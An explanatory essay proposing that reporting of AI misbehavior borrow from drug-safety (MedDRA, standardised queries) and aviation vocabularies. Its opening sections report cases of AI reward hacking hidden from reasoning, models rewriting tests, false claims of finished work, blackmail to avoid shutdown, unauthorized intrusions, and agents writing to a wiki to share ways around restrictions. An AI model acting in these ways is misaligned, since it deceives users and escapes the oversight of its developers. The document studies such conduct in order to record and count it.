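# Aviation and drug-safety reporting vocabularies as models for AI misbehavior reports

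## What AI misbehavior reports contain and why they are hard to compare

A safety reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong from people who do not work together, translates them into standard terms, and stores them so that people can search and count them. Aviation and medicine have run such systems for decades. If a doctor in Lisbon and a drug company in Osaka describe the same drug reaction in different words, a regulator can still count the two reports together.

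Artificial intelligence has no reporting vocabulary in general use like those of aviation and drug safety. When an AI model cheats on a task, breaks into a computer without authorization or gives a false account of its own work, the developer usually decides whether to publish the incident, how to describe it and which figures to include. Much of what developers publish appears in system cards, which describe tests and observed behavior of the models they release.

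### Spontaneous misbehavior and its neighbors

An AI model misbehaves spontaneously when it acts against the intentions of its user or developer in a way that nobody deliberately built in or tried to elicit. A typical case is a coding agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass, when the user wanted working code.

Misuse is different because a person wants the conduct, as when someone talks a model into writing malware even though the developer forbids it. Researchers also provoke bad behavior on purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and adds cases of sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Experiments like the blackmail ones show what a model can do in a situation the researchers chose, but give little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

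Some tests fall in between. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during tests of hacking skill. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The testers wanted the models to hack, but not to hack a real company. The intrusions barely count as spontaneous under the definition above, and a report that left out the instructions would mislead readers.

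Misbehavior is hardest to separate from ordinary error. A model that adds up a column wrongly has made a mistake, but one that edits the answer key so that the wrong total passes has misbehaved, because the user would have forbidden the edit. Many models also give false summaries of what they have done, and these are harder to classify. According to the forum post *why do models task game*, the written reasoning before such a summary often contains no plan to deceive, only a remark like "Let me summarize what I've done." The post also describes a correlation, across many models, between cheating on agent tasks and inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a nonexistent software tool. The explanation could be a general habit of bluffing or a common cause such as the developer's priorities. A reporting system that required proof of intent would miss most of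 these cases.

### What developers publish now

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts the conduct under the heading "specification gaming, cheating and overreach." Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Elsewhere the report uses the term "reward hacking," which means gaming the score that a model receives in training in the same way. Cheng (2026) quotes that passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The passage describes a small training run, "not part of any production model," that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by a relative 61%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.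 In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the pressure caused the model to leave them out.

These three figures describe one run but use different units. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise applies to them directly. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, and openly discussed hacks would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. That is a drop of a tenth, but the use of hacking vocabulary fell by 61%, so the word count must be measuring something else, perhaps how much the model wrote about each hack. The passage Cheng quotes also gives the share of hacks that were silent but not the number of episodes, so readers can't tell how often the model hacked.

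Later in October, Google changed the measure. It reported that *successful* cheating attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, had dropped to zero for its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and that unsupported claims had halved compared with Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* (O’Shei, 2026) summarizes both results. A model that tried to cheat a hundred times and failed each time would also score zero. Without a stated figure for Argon, readers can't work out how many unsupported claims Carbon made.

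Anthropic's newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, dates from November. (Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) One of the card's measures is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This affects how far the other results can be trusted, though it is not itself misbehavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) objects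 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The objection is a good one, because a model that behaves much better under test than in use could produce the same 43% as a model that changes only slightly.

Anthropic describes the overall level of risk in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the grade at "low." Such a grade may honestly summarize expert judgment, but no one outside the company can tell how many more incidents would change it again.

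*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue of September 7, reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-lookup task and were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to pool answers and share techniques for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share "AI misalignment incidents." The 18,000 figure counts posts, so it does not show how many agents took part or how many others did the same task without posting.

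### Why the figures do not line up

Ranking these numbers would be misleading because 36.4% is a share of hacks in one training run and 43% is a share of audit transcripts. A model could score high on either while rarely misbehaving in use. The 18,000 posts could be one incident or thousands.

An incident rate can mislead because it depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four intrusions, or one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also had access but that the search missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity, or one in 120 million. The second rate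 is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search added many transcripts with little or no opportunity for this kind of intrusion. Anthropic also left out of its count, for the time being, an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The problem extends beyond system cards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed laws, databases and proposed reporting forms and found that they define and classify incidents inconsistently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event," while the OECD's definition of an incident and the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" both require that harm has followed. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," including one kind that requires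 no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, a condition close to the distinction drawn above between spontaneous and elicited behavior.

The silent reward hacks in Google's training run hurt nobody, so they fall outside the European and OECD definitions, and probably California's, but a researcher studying concealment would want to collect exactly these cases. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. For the wiki posts, the answer changes the total by a factor of thousands.

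Categories vary as much as definitions. Some schemes sort incidents by technical cause and others by the harm done. The AI Incident Database hosts several of both kinds but has not applied any of them to all its entries. Sidhu and colleagues do not regard this variety as a fault in itself, since different schemes help answer different questions. That is fair for a single database, but variety is much less helpful when each company has a private scheme and no two companies share one.

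The review also raises a problem that any new vocabulary will face, that of choosing categories that stay meaningful as the technology changes, without constant revisions that prevent comparisons over time. In its example, a scheme based on AI methods and written before the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other." But if the scheme is revised every year, a rise in some category may reflect only the revision.

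### Who reports to whom in medicine and aviation

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, chiefly after they go on sale. Trials before approval usually involve too few people, over too short a time, to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand. So doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected reactions to the manufacturer or to a national authority, without having to prove that the drug caused the harm. Regulators require manufacturers to pass on certain cases, and national centers forward reports to a World Health Organization database in Uppsala, Sweden. The aim is to notice a pattern early enough to investigate it and, if necessary, change the warnings or withdraw the product.

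The basic unit of aviation reporting is the occurrence, which is any reportable safety event, from a minor incident to an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airlines report occurrences to their national authorities, and official investigators examine accidents and serious incidents. Governments send standard reports on the more serious cases to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

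In both fields, someone outside the organization where an event took place reads the report alongside reports from that organization's competitors. An AI developer, by contrast, often finds, names and counts the events and publishes the result itself.

### Coding, verbatim and agreement

Pooling reports depends on coding, which means assigning a standard term or number to the free text of a report. The reporter's own words, called the verbatim, stay in the record beside the code. In the wiki case, the researchers wrote that the agents "found a way to use their read access to write information." One coder could reasonably file this under "bypassed an access restriction." Another, considering what the agents did next, could just as reasonably choose "cheated on the task" or "unauthorized communication between agents." A later reader can use the verbatim to see what the coder had to work with,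 and to recode the report if the list of terms changes.

If coders often disagree, the counts depend on who did the coding. The usual check is to have two people code the same reports independently and compute their inter-rater agreement, commonly as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 reports into "cheating" and "overreach" and agree on 80. The first uses "cheating" for 60 reports and the second for 50. By chance, they would both choose "cheating" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both choose "overreach" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

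Now suppose each coder labels 90 of the 100 reports "cheating" and they agree on 82. Kappa is exactly zero, even though the raw agreement is slightly higher than before, because chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement. Collections of AI reports could easily be this lopsided, with one common behavior and a few rare, alarming ones. Readers could then learn almost nothing from the percentage of agreement alone about whether the coders can recognize the rare ones.

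### The separate jobs of a reporting system

Choosing good terms is only part of the work. A reporting system has several jobs, and the older fields mostly built a separate instrument for each:

- Deciding what counts as a report. Someone has to rule on whether a hack in a training run belongs in the collection, and whether 18,000 posts make one entry or many.
- Naming what happened. Drug safety does this with a large medical dictionary called MedDRA, and aviation with ICAO's ADREP taxonomy.
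- Grading severity. Anthropic's "low" grades the risk from a whole model. It does not tell anyone which of the four intrusions was the worst.
- Recording possible causes. In those intrusions the candidates include the faulty network setup, the instructions that described a simulation, the absence of the usual cyber safeguards and the models' own conduct, and a form with room for one cause would lose the rest.
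- Retrieving and counting. An analyst must find every report of a problem, whatever term the coder chose, and then judge whether the number is high for the amount of use, which outsiders seldom know.

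## The five levels and twice-yearly releases of MedDRA

Drug regulators and manufacturers use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA, to name what happened to a patient. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups, owns the dictionary. It has about 90,000 terms on five levels, and coders choose only from the lowest level.

### From "queasy" to a class of disorders

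*What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, a help page for Oracle's safety software, traces the word "queasy" through the hierarchy. If a patient says a new tablet makes her "queasy," the coder picks the Lowest Level Term "Feeling queasy," which belongs to the Preferred Term "Nausea." The three levels above "Nausea" follow automatically.

| Level | Term for "queasy" | Number of terms |
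|---|---|---|
| System Organ Class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |
| High Level Group Term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| High Level Term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,739 |
| Preferred Term | Nausea | 27,163 |
| Lowest Level Term | Feeling queasy | 91,082 |

The bottom figure is for version 29.0, released on March 1, 2026, and comes from IntuitionLabs' *MedDRA & WHODrug* (2025), a clinical-trial coding guide that the company has since updated. The other four are for version 28.1, released in September 2025, and come from LIMSWiki's *MedDRA*. The top three still hold for 29.0 because, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub, that release added no classes or group terms, and it added one High Level Term but lost another in a merger. The number of Preferred Terms has probably grown a little. Version 29.1 was due in September 2026, and September releases change only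 the two lowest levels.

To keep coding consistent, coders choose only the lowest term, so they make one subjective choice instead of five. According to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), every Lowest Level Term has exactly one Preferred Term above it, and the dictionary fixes the rest of the path. If coders also had to choose the class, one coder might put a migraine patient's nausea under nervous system disorders and another coder might put it under gastrointestinal disorders.

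The bottom level accommodates the different ways people word their reports. Some Lowest Level Terms are synonyms, such as "Joint inflammation" for "Arthritis," and others are abbreviations or different word orders. Some are more detailed than their Preferred Term, such as "Bruising of face" under "Contusion." ICH also allows quasi-synonyms, which differ somewhat in meaning but are treated as the same in the dictionary. For example, "Bilateral otitis externa," an inflammation of both outer ears, sits under "Otitis externa." Colloquial terms are allowed too, although not all of them have a unique translation in every language.

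Analysts usually count reports by Preferred Term, so bruised faces and bruised legs go into one total. They can still count at the level below if the location matters. Preferred Terms can be quite specific. Viral, bacterial and cryptococcal meningitis each have one, because ICH distinguishes cause and pathology at this level.

Each term also has an eight-digit code with no meaning of its own. The code doesn't indicate the term's class or level, so the term can keep it when moved to another part of the hierarchy.

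Coders can't invent terms. If no term in the dictionary exactly matches the reporter's wording, they use medical judgment to find one that represents it adequately. If none does, IntuitionLabs advises that their organization should ask the maintainers for a new one. Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, codes each report before it enters the adverse event database, according to its *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*, so people who search the database work with terms already chosen for them.

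### One term under several classes

Influenza is both an infection and a disease of the airways, so MedDRA places it in both classes. ICH calls this multiaxiality. Analysts can find the influenza reports whether they study infections or respiratory disorders. The links come with the dictionary and are the same for every user.

Each Preferred Term has one primary class, and a table covering all 27 classes lists the term only there so that the same reports aren't counted twice. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports 25,592 Preferred Terms in 39,647 places, so adding up the classes without this rule would overcount the terms by 55%. But an analyst studying a single class can easily miss terms by reading only its primary list. Vascular disorders was the primary class for 342 of the 1,849 Preferred Terms linked to it, so its primary list would leave out four in five.

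The primary class is normally the part of the body where the disorder appears. ICH makes exceptions for congenital conditions, tumors and infections, which go under those headings wherever in the body they occur. This keeps infections together in routine tables, making a cluster easier to notice. If a condition fits two of the exceptions, a fixed order determines its primary class. A congenital teratoma, a tumor present from birth, is classed first as congenital and second as a tumor.

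Some classes have no such links. Laboratory findings appear only under "Investigations", so an abnormal liver test is not listed under liver disorders. Analysts have to search for it separately, and for this they can use the Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are ready-made lists of terms that may concern one condition.

### What MedDRA leaves out

MedDRA has no terms for "rare nausea" or "frequent nausea." ICH excludes such words because the dictionary describes effects in individual patients, and one patient's report can't establish how common a reaction is. Analysts have to work that out from many reports and some knowledge of how many people took the drug.

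MedDRA also excludes severity, except where it is essential to a term's meaning, as with degrees of intellectual disability. If "mild nausea" and "severe nausea" were separate terms, reports of nausea would be split between them, and a coder would have to decide which one "queasy" belonged under. Severity is better recorded in its own field, so that an analyst can count all the nausea reports first and sort them by severity afterwards. MedDRA excludes laboratory values as well. There are terms for increased or abnormal results, but the actual value, such as a sodium reading, belongs elsewhere in the record.

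Product names mostly belong in other dictionaries, though MedDRA includes the generic names of a few common drugs, such as digoxin, together with the adverse events associated with them. Doing this for every drug would be impractical. WHODrug, the usual dictionary for medicines, has more than 688,000 product names, according to IntuitionLabs, and pairing each name with every Preferred Term would produce over 18 billion terms. Recording the drug and reaction in separate fields avoids this and lets analysts compare nausea across drugs without first deciding which products' terms mean the same thing.

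MedDRA also excludes the patient's age and sex and the design of a clinical trial. These may be important to understanding a report, but they don't change what a term such as "nausea" means.

### Change requests and releases

The MedDRA Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) maintains the dictionary under ICH's supervision. Users send it change requests, and its medical officers, including an international panel, check that the requests are medically accurate and follow the dictionary's conventions. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who work at the MSSO, describe the process in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025). English releases come out on March 1 and September 1, and versions in 23 other languages follow two weeks later. Companies pay for subscriptions according to their turnover, while regulators get the dictionary free.

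March releases are usually complex, meaning they can change any level of the hierarchy. September releases are simple and change only Preferred Terms and Lowest Level Terms. RegIntelHub reported that the MSSO processed 1,380 requests for version 29.0 and approved 1,042, or about three quarters. The simple release of September 2022 had a similar approval rate, with 871 approvals, 210 refusals and two requests held over. ICH gives subscribers an explanation of every change it considered, including those it refused, so a company can see why its request failed and other companies can avoid making the same one.

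The upper levels of MedDRA hardly change. Between September 2022 and September 2025, MedDRA gained 1,571 Preferred Terms and 4,803 Lowest Level Terms, a growth of about 6% at each level. It gained only two High Level Terms, and the numbers of group terms and classes stayed the same. The maintainers do sometimes move individual terms within this structure by promoting a Lowest Level Term to a Preferred Term, demoting a Preferred Term or giving a Preferred Term a new primary class.

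When a Lowest Level Term goes out of use, the maintainers mark it "non-current" and keep it in the dictionary. Coders should no longer choose it, but old reports that contain it remain readable and searchable. ICH applies the mark to terms that are vague, ambiguous, outdated or misspelled. One is "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea," which combines three concepts and sits under "Vomiting." Another is "HAV," which could mean a hepatitis A infection or a test for it.

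Version 29.0 has 9,363 non-current terms, about a tenth of the bottom level. There were 9,304 in September 2022, so the net increase over three and a half years was only 59. ICH notes that non-current terms may come from the older dictionaries used to build MedDRA. The small increase suggests that most of them do, and that the maintainers now add few terms that they later make non-current.

### Old reports under a new version

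A new release can change the number of reports counted under a term even if no new reports have come in. For instance, if a Lowest Level Term becomes a Preferred Term, its reports move from the old Preferred Term's total to a new total of their own. An organization therefore has to decide whether to recode its old reports or leave them coded in the original MedDRA version.

Recoding old reports in the new version makes them comparable with new ones, but it changes past totals. If old reports keep their original codes, the database preserves what analysts saw at the time but contains a mix of versions. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* (2023), a best-practice article, recommends recording the version with the data, storing every version used and keeping the ability to recode. It also recommends having a process to assess how changed terms affect old data before moving to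 a new version.

Safety software supports both choices. In Veeva's system, new cases normally use the new version once an administrator activates it, while cases already in process keep the old one unless someone updates them. According to Veeva's documentation, the software can also replace non-current terms in bulk without changing the reported words. Oracle's *Recode a MedDRA or MedDRA J dictionary* describes a "view only" mode that lists the cases and fields a recode would affect, so a company can review the changes before making them.

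Organizations that exchange reports also have to switch versions at about the same time, or one side may send terms that the other side's software does not yet contain. The Danish Medicines Agency asks the parties in the reporting network to coordinate the date in its *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026). All the terms in a single case report must come from one version.

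### COVID-19 and the release of April 2020

MedDRA version 23.0 came out on March 1, 2020, without any terms for COVID-19. Doctors were already treating patients for the disease, sometimes with drugs meant for other conditions, and coders had no precise way to record the infection. On April 19, the MSSO issued 68 new terms outside the regular release cycle. Two webinars that week reached more than 1,100 users.

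The terms covered suspected and asymptomatic infection, tests, exposure, prevention and treatment. Most of the structure they needed already existed, so the maintainers didn't have to add a class for the pandemic to the existing 27. They added one High Level Term, "Coronavirus infections," under the class for infections. They put most diagnostic terms under "Investigations," and treatment and exposure terms under the classes for medical procedures and injuries.

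Further releases filled in what the first one could not:

| Release | New COVID-19 terms |
|---|---|
| April 2020 (out of cycle) | 68 |
| September 2020 | 61 |
| March 2021 | 26 |
| September 2021 | 19 |
| March 2022 | more than 50 |
| September 2022 | 11 |
| March 2023 | 8 |

The emergency release supplied fewer than a third of the terms that MedDRA had gained by March 2023. The March 2021 release had terms for infection present at birth and for the lasting illness after COVID-19, which doctors could hardly have described well in April 2020. Many of the March 2022 additions concerned vaccination. The September 2022 release added "COVID-19 rebound" as a Lowest Level Term under the Preferred Term "COVID-19." An analyst who counts only Preferred Terms won't see the rebounds that coders have recorded.

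O'Hare and colleagues judge the response a success, which is unsurprising since they work for the MSSO, but they also report problems. Regulators had different timetables, approval procedures and degrees of readiness, and some national authorities and users adopted the new terms late. For a while, two countries could have coded the same illness differently because only one had loaded the update. The emergency release also kept the number 23.0, so a later analyst could not tell from the version number alone whether a coder in spring 2020 had the new terms.

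### How often coders agree

IntuitionLabs cites a study by Toneatti and colleagues in which two coders coded the same adverse events and chose different Preferred Terms for about 12% of them. Adjudicators judged that 13% of the events were coded inaccurately. A systematic review also reports 12% disagreement between two coders, and reports that 8% of codes departed from the original description. The review's 12% may well be the Toneatti result counted again, so it adds little confidence in that figure.

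A 12% disagreement rate gives a good kappa, because two coders choosing from thousands of terms seldom agree by chance. If the most common term accounted for 20% of each coder's choices and the rest were thinly spread, chance agreement would be about 4%, and kappa would be (0.88 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or 0.875.

Coding appears much less consistent in hard cases. In a survey of Norwegian drug-safety coders, only 36% chose the reference code for ambiguous descriptions. The survey used difficult cases, so this figure does not contradict the 12%, but it suggests that the everyday average includes a group of reports on which coders mostly disagree. Lay language is a common cause. "Dizziness" can be coded as either "Dizziness" or "Vertigo," and "chest tightness" as either chest discomfort or angina, a heart condition.

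Some of these differences do little harm, because two neighboring Preferred Terms may belong to the same High Level Term and be counted together at that level. Others hide a serious problem. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the original report described mild "emotional lability" among patients who took the drug. A later review found that many of these cases involved suicidal thoughts. Two coders following the same company convention could have agreed on "emotional lability" and still misled readers. An agreement study would miss this error, but comparing the codes with the verbatim text would reveal it.

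The systematic review found that MedDRA also seems to have made adverse events harder to detect statistically, because its codes divide them into so many subgroups. For example, twenty reports of one problem may stand out under a single term but not if they are split evenly across five.

### A branch for false claims of finished work

AI models sometimes tell users that work is complete when it isn't. The sketch below, which isn't from any existing dictionary, shows what a MedDRA-style branch for this behavior could look like.

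| Level | Sketched term |
|---|---|
| Class | The model's accounts of its own work |
| High Level Group Term | False or unsupported accounts |
| High Level Term | False statements about task progress |
| Preferred Term | Unfinished work reported as finished |
| Lowest Level Terms | "Said it was done but it wasn't"; "Placeholder code called complete"; "Marked the bug fixed without changing anything"; "Lied about finishing" |

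A user might write, "It told me the import tool was ready, but half the functions are empty." The coder picks "Placeholder code called complete," which determines the other four levels. If the user adds that the model claimed to have run tests when it had run none, the report needs a second term, perhaps "Check reported but not performed." Using a single term for both would be a mistake because it would combine separate problems, as "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea" does.

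"Lied about finishing" is the most useful entry at the lowest level. Users will write it often, but they will seldom be able to show that the model intended to deceive them. MedDRA allows quasi-synonyms, and an AI dictionary that does the same can treat "lied about finishing" as equivalent to "unfinished work reported as finished" without endorsing the accusation, which remains in the verbatim text. The Preferred Term should not include intent. Medicine can give viral meningitis its own term because a laboratory can identify the virus, whereas someone reporting a false summary usually has no comparable test for what caused it.

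MedDRA's exclusions would carry over to AI reports almost unchanged. The model's name and version, the severity of the consequences, the test conditions and whether the attempt succeeded would each have a field outside the vocabulary. A term for cheating would therefore also cover the failed attempts that Google's figure for Gemini 4 Carbon left out.

Multiaxiality would help with conduct that belongs in two classes. When a coding agent rewrites a failing test, people studying cheating and people studying unauthorized changes to files should both find the report. A primary class would prevent double counting, but it would not settle which term to choose. The three possible readings of the German wiki case would still produce three codes, unless the coding rules required coders to enter all of them.

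The main objection to building such a dictionary now is that MedDRA organized concepts that medicine already shared. Doctors recognized nausea long before it had an eight-digit MedDRA code, and COSTART, an older American list of reaction terms, already included it. The AI field has no comparable set of shared concepts. Google used "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for closely related behavior in the same report, and other developers may distinguish the terms differently. A hierarchy built on such terms could give a false impression of agreement and then be hard to change.

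ICH writes in its MedDRA guide that the terminology "was not developed as a formal classification or taxonomy." The same level can be more specific in one class than in another, and most of the naming rules have exceptions. The 27 classes don't follow a single principle either. MedDRA groups infections by cause, gastrointestinal disorders by site, and surgical procedures by purpose. Medicine could pool its reports with a scheme this untidy, so AI developers don't need a theory of misbehavior before they start.

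That answer works for the upper levels but not for the Preferred Terms. ICH wants each Preferred Term to be unambiguous and express a single medical concept, and a flexible hierarchy doesn't make a vague term below it more precise. "Reward hacking" would make a poor Preferred Term today because two developers could use it to count different things. "Unfinished work reported as finished" is better because a coder can often check it against the files and the log. MedDRA contains symptoms as well as diagnoses, and a patient can report queasiness without knowing its cause. An AI dictionary would do best to start with the equivalent of symptoms, meaning acts that an outsider can observe, and add diagnoses once researchers agree on them.

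COVID-19 is only a partial precedent for naming something new. The disease had one identified virus and a test for it, yet MedDRA's maintainers still needed six more releases to fill out the vocabulary. Terms for AI behavior would probably split and merge more often, so they would need version labels and non-current marks from the first release.

Releases every six months could work for AI reports, even though Anthropic published system cards for two sets of models three weeks apart. Model names stay out of the vocabulary, so a new model needs a new term only if it behaves in a new way. For new behavior, the maintainers would need an emergency route like the one the MSSO used in April 2020, preferably with a new version number.

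## Standardised queries that find one problem under many terms

An analyst who suspects a drug of causing anxiety can miss the problem by counting only the reports coded "Anxiety." Other coders may have chosen "Nervousness," "Panic attack," "Panic disorder" or "Generalized anxiety disorder," each a separate Preferred Term. In *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs) for Safety Signal Detection*, slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Jeng compares a "Drug X" with a control treatment. The safety signal may become apparent only when the analyst counts all five terms together.

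Terms related to the liver, for example, sit in 12 different System Organ Classes, so moving up the MedDRA hierarchy doesn't bring them together. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working groups bring regulators and drug companies together, covers the usual remedy in a 2016 report. *Development and Rational Use of Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs)* describes ready-made lists that can take Preferred Terms from any part of the dictionary.

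Most of the work on SMQs is now maintenance. CIOMS's *Working groups* page notes that the need for new ones has declined. RegIntelHub reported that the March 2026 MedDRA release added no SMQs, but that 255 of its changes to Preferred Terms affected existing ones.

### How experts build and test a query

In the process CIOMS describes, a MedDRA user who wants a new SMQ has to explain why the hierarchy isn't enough. If an ICH panel agrees, the dictionary's maintainers draft a definition of the condition and a list of candidate terms. A team of experts then runs the list on real safety databases, ideally one from a regulator and one from a large company, because coding habits differ. They test it on drugs known to cause the condition, and often on drugs that probably don't, and read the results.

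The results help the team sort the terms into two scopes. Narrow terms very likely represent the condition, while broad terms may or may not. For dementia, "Vascular dementia" is narrow and "Memory impairment" is broad. A narrow search uses only the narrow terms, and a broad search uses both kinds.

The broad terms help more for some drugs than for others. In an early test of a query for rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, a company searched its reports on two products. For the first, the narrow terms found 30 reports and the broad terms added 221, but only 73 of the 251 (29%) met the team's criteria for a potential case. Most of the rest mentioned muscle pain and nothing else relevant. For the second product, 247 of 318 reports (78%) met the criteria.

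Some SMQs are hierarchical, meaning they combine smaller queries that can also be used alone. The SMQ for shortages of blood cells has four parts, including one for red cells and one for platelets.

According to CIOMS, the testing shows that a query finds "a reasonable pool" of reports to review, but not what share of those reports are true cases.

### Anaphylaxis on three invented reports

Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction, and doctors often report its symptoms without naming it. A narrow search misses those reports, while a broad search returns every patient with a rash. The SMQ for anaphylaxis therefore has a third option, an algorithm that combines terms. Category A holds the narrow terms, such as "Anaphylactic shock." The broad terms fall into B (breathing), C (skin and swelling) and D (circulation). The rule is:

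A or (B and C) or (D and (B or C))

In other words, a report qualifies with one narrow term, or with broad terms from any two of the three categories.

| Invented report | Terms chosen by the coder | Narrow search | Broad search | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hives and wheezing ten minutes after an injection | Urticaria (C), Wheezing (B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Itching and hives, no other symptoms | Pruritus (C), Urticaria (C) | No | Yes | No |
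| A cough in week 2 of treatment, a rash in week 15 | Cough (B), Rash (C) | No | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm handles the first two reports well. The third is almost certainly a false match, since the rule takes no account of dates.

In a regulator's database, the narrow search found one report for a drug known to cause anaphylaxis, the broad search found 285, and the algorithm found 52. Much of the difference came from 183 reports of hives. For a drug without an anaphylaxis warning, the three figures were 0, 23 and 4. The testers read a cross-section of the reports and preferred the algorithm, but CIOMS doesn't say how many of the 52 patients had anaphylaxis.

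### Algorithmic queries in 107 drug applications

Tieu and Breder (2018) ran a much larger evaluation in *A Critical Evaluation of Safety Signal Analysis Using Algorithmic Standardised MedDRA Queries*, applying seven algorithmic SMQs to the trial data in 107 applications to the FDA, which covered 350,550 treated patients. The queries matched 103,928 patients (about 30%) without the algorithms and 5,630 with them. After two reviewers checked whether the symptoms in each combination had overlapped in time, 3,489 patients remained.

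The effect varied greatly between conditions. For anaphylaxis, the algorithm reduced the number of patients from 32,393 to 4,309, and the time check reduced it to 2,446. For neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, the number fell from 24,896 to 41 and then to 18. The lupus query gives each broad term a weight from 1 to 3 and requires a total of at least 7. No patient reached 7, so all 20 matches came from narrow terms.

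Tieu and Breder conclude that the algorithms and the time check made retrieval more specific. This is plausible, but they did not verify which patients had each condition, so their data can't show how many true cases these steps removed along with the false ones. Some matches that passed the time check are also doubtful. In the anaphylaxis matches that passed, the skin symptoms lasted 112 days on average, which is very long for a sudden reaction, and long-lasting symptoms are more likely to overlap with others by chance.

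The study found problems with narrow terms too. The most common one behind the neuroleptic malignant syndrome matches was serotonin syndrome, which is a different illness. Adding narrow and broad matches together would also count some patients twice, because 87 of the 126 narrow terms in the anaphylaxis data overlapped with a match on broad terms.

The FDA has its own fixed queries for trial data, some of which include time limits or laboratory values. For example, a case can match the query for drug-induced muscle injury if muscle pain, weakness and a urine abnormality all start within seven days of each other. AI reports could support time limits more easily than most medical reports, since an agent's logs usually have timestamps.

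### Terms too fine for a drug label

Doctors reading a drug's label face the same problem as the analyst looking for anxiety. If the label lists several near-synonyms separately, each with a small percentage, the reaction looks rarer than it is. An SMQ doesn't fix this because it may list a diagnosis together with its symptoms and laboratory tests. Companies and regulators have therefore made their own groupings, with uneven results.

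*Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)*, by Grosse-Michaelis, Rao and colleagues, gives examples from real drug labels. One label listed "Intestinal perforation" and "Large intestinal perforation" separately from "Gastrointestinal perforation." Another grouped depressed mood and completed suicide under "Depression." For a third drug, "Neuropathy" covered 22 terms on the label in one jurisdiction and nine in another.

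CIOMS's *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024) proposes common principles for grouping MedDRA terms in drug labeling. Groups should contain only near-synonyms, their contents should be public, and they must not hide clinically meaningful information. For example, "Hyperkalaemia" (high blood potassium) and "Blood potassium increased" would share a group, but "Blood potassium abnormal" would be excluded because the level might be low. Use would be voluntary. So far the project has produced principles and five worked examples, but it is undecided who would own and maintain the groupings.

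The principles would suit system cards. A single rate for "deception" could combine cases where a model reported unfinished work as finished with cases where it deliberately tampered with logs, which is as unhelpful as combining low mood with suicide. If developers published the list of terms behind the rate, readers could at least see what it combines.

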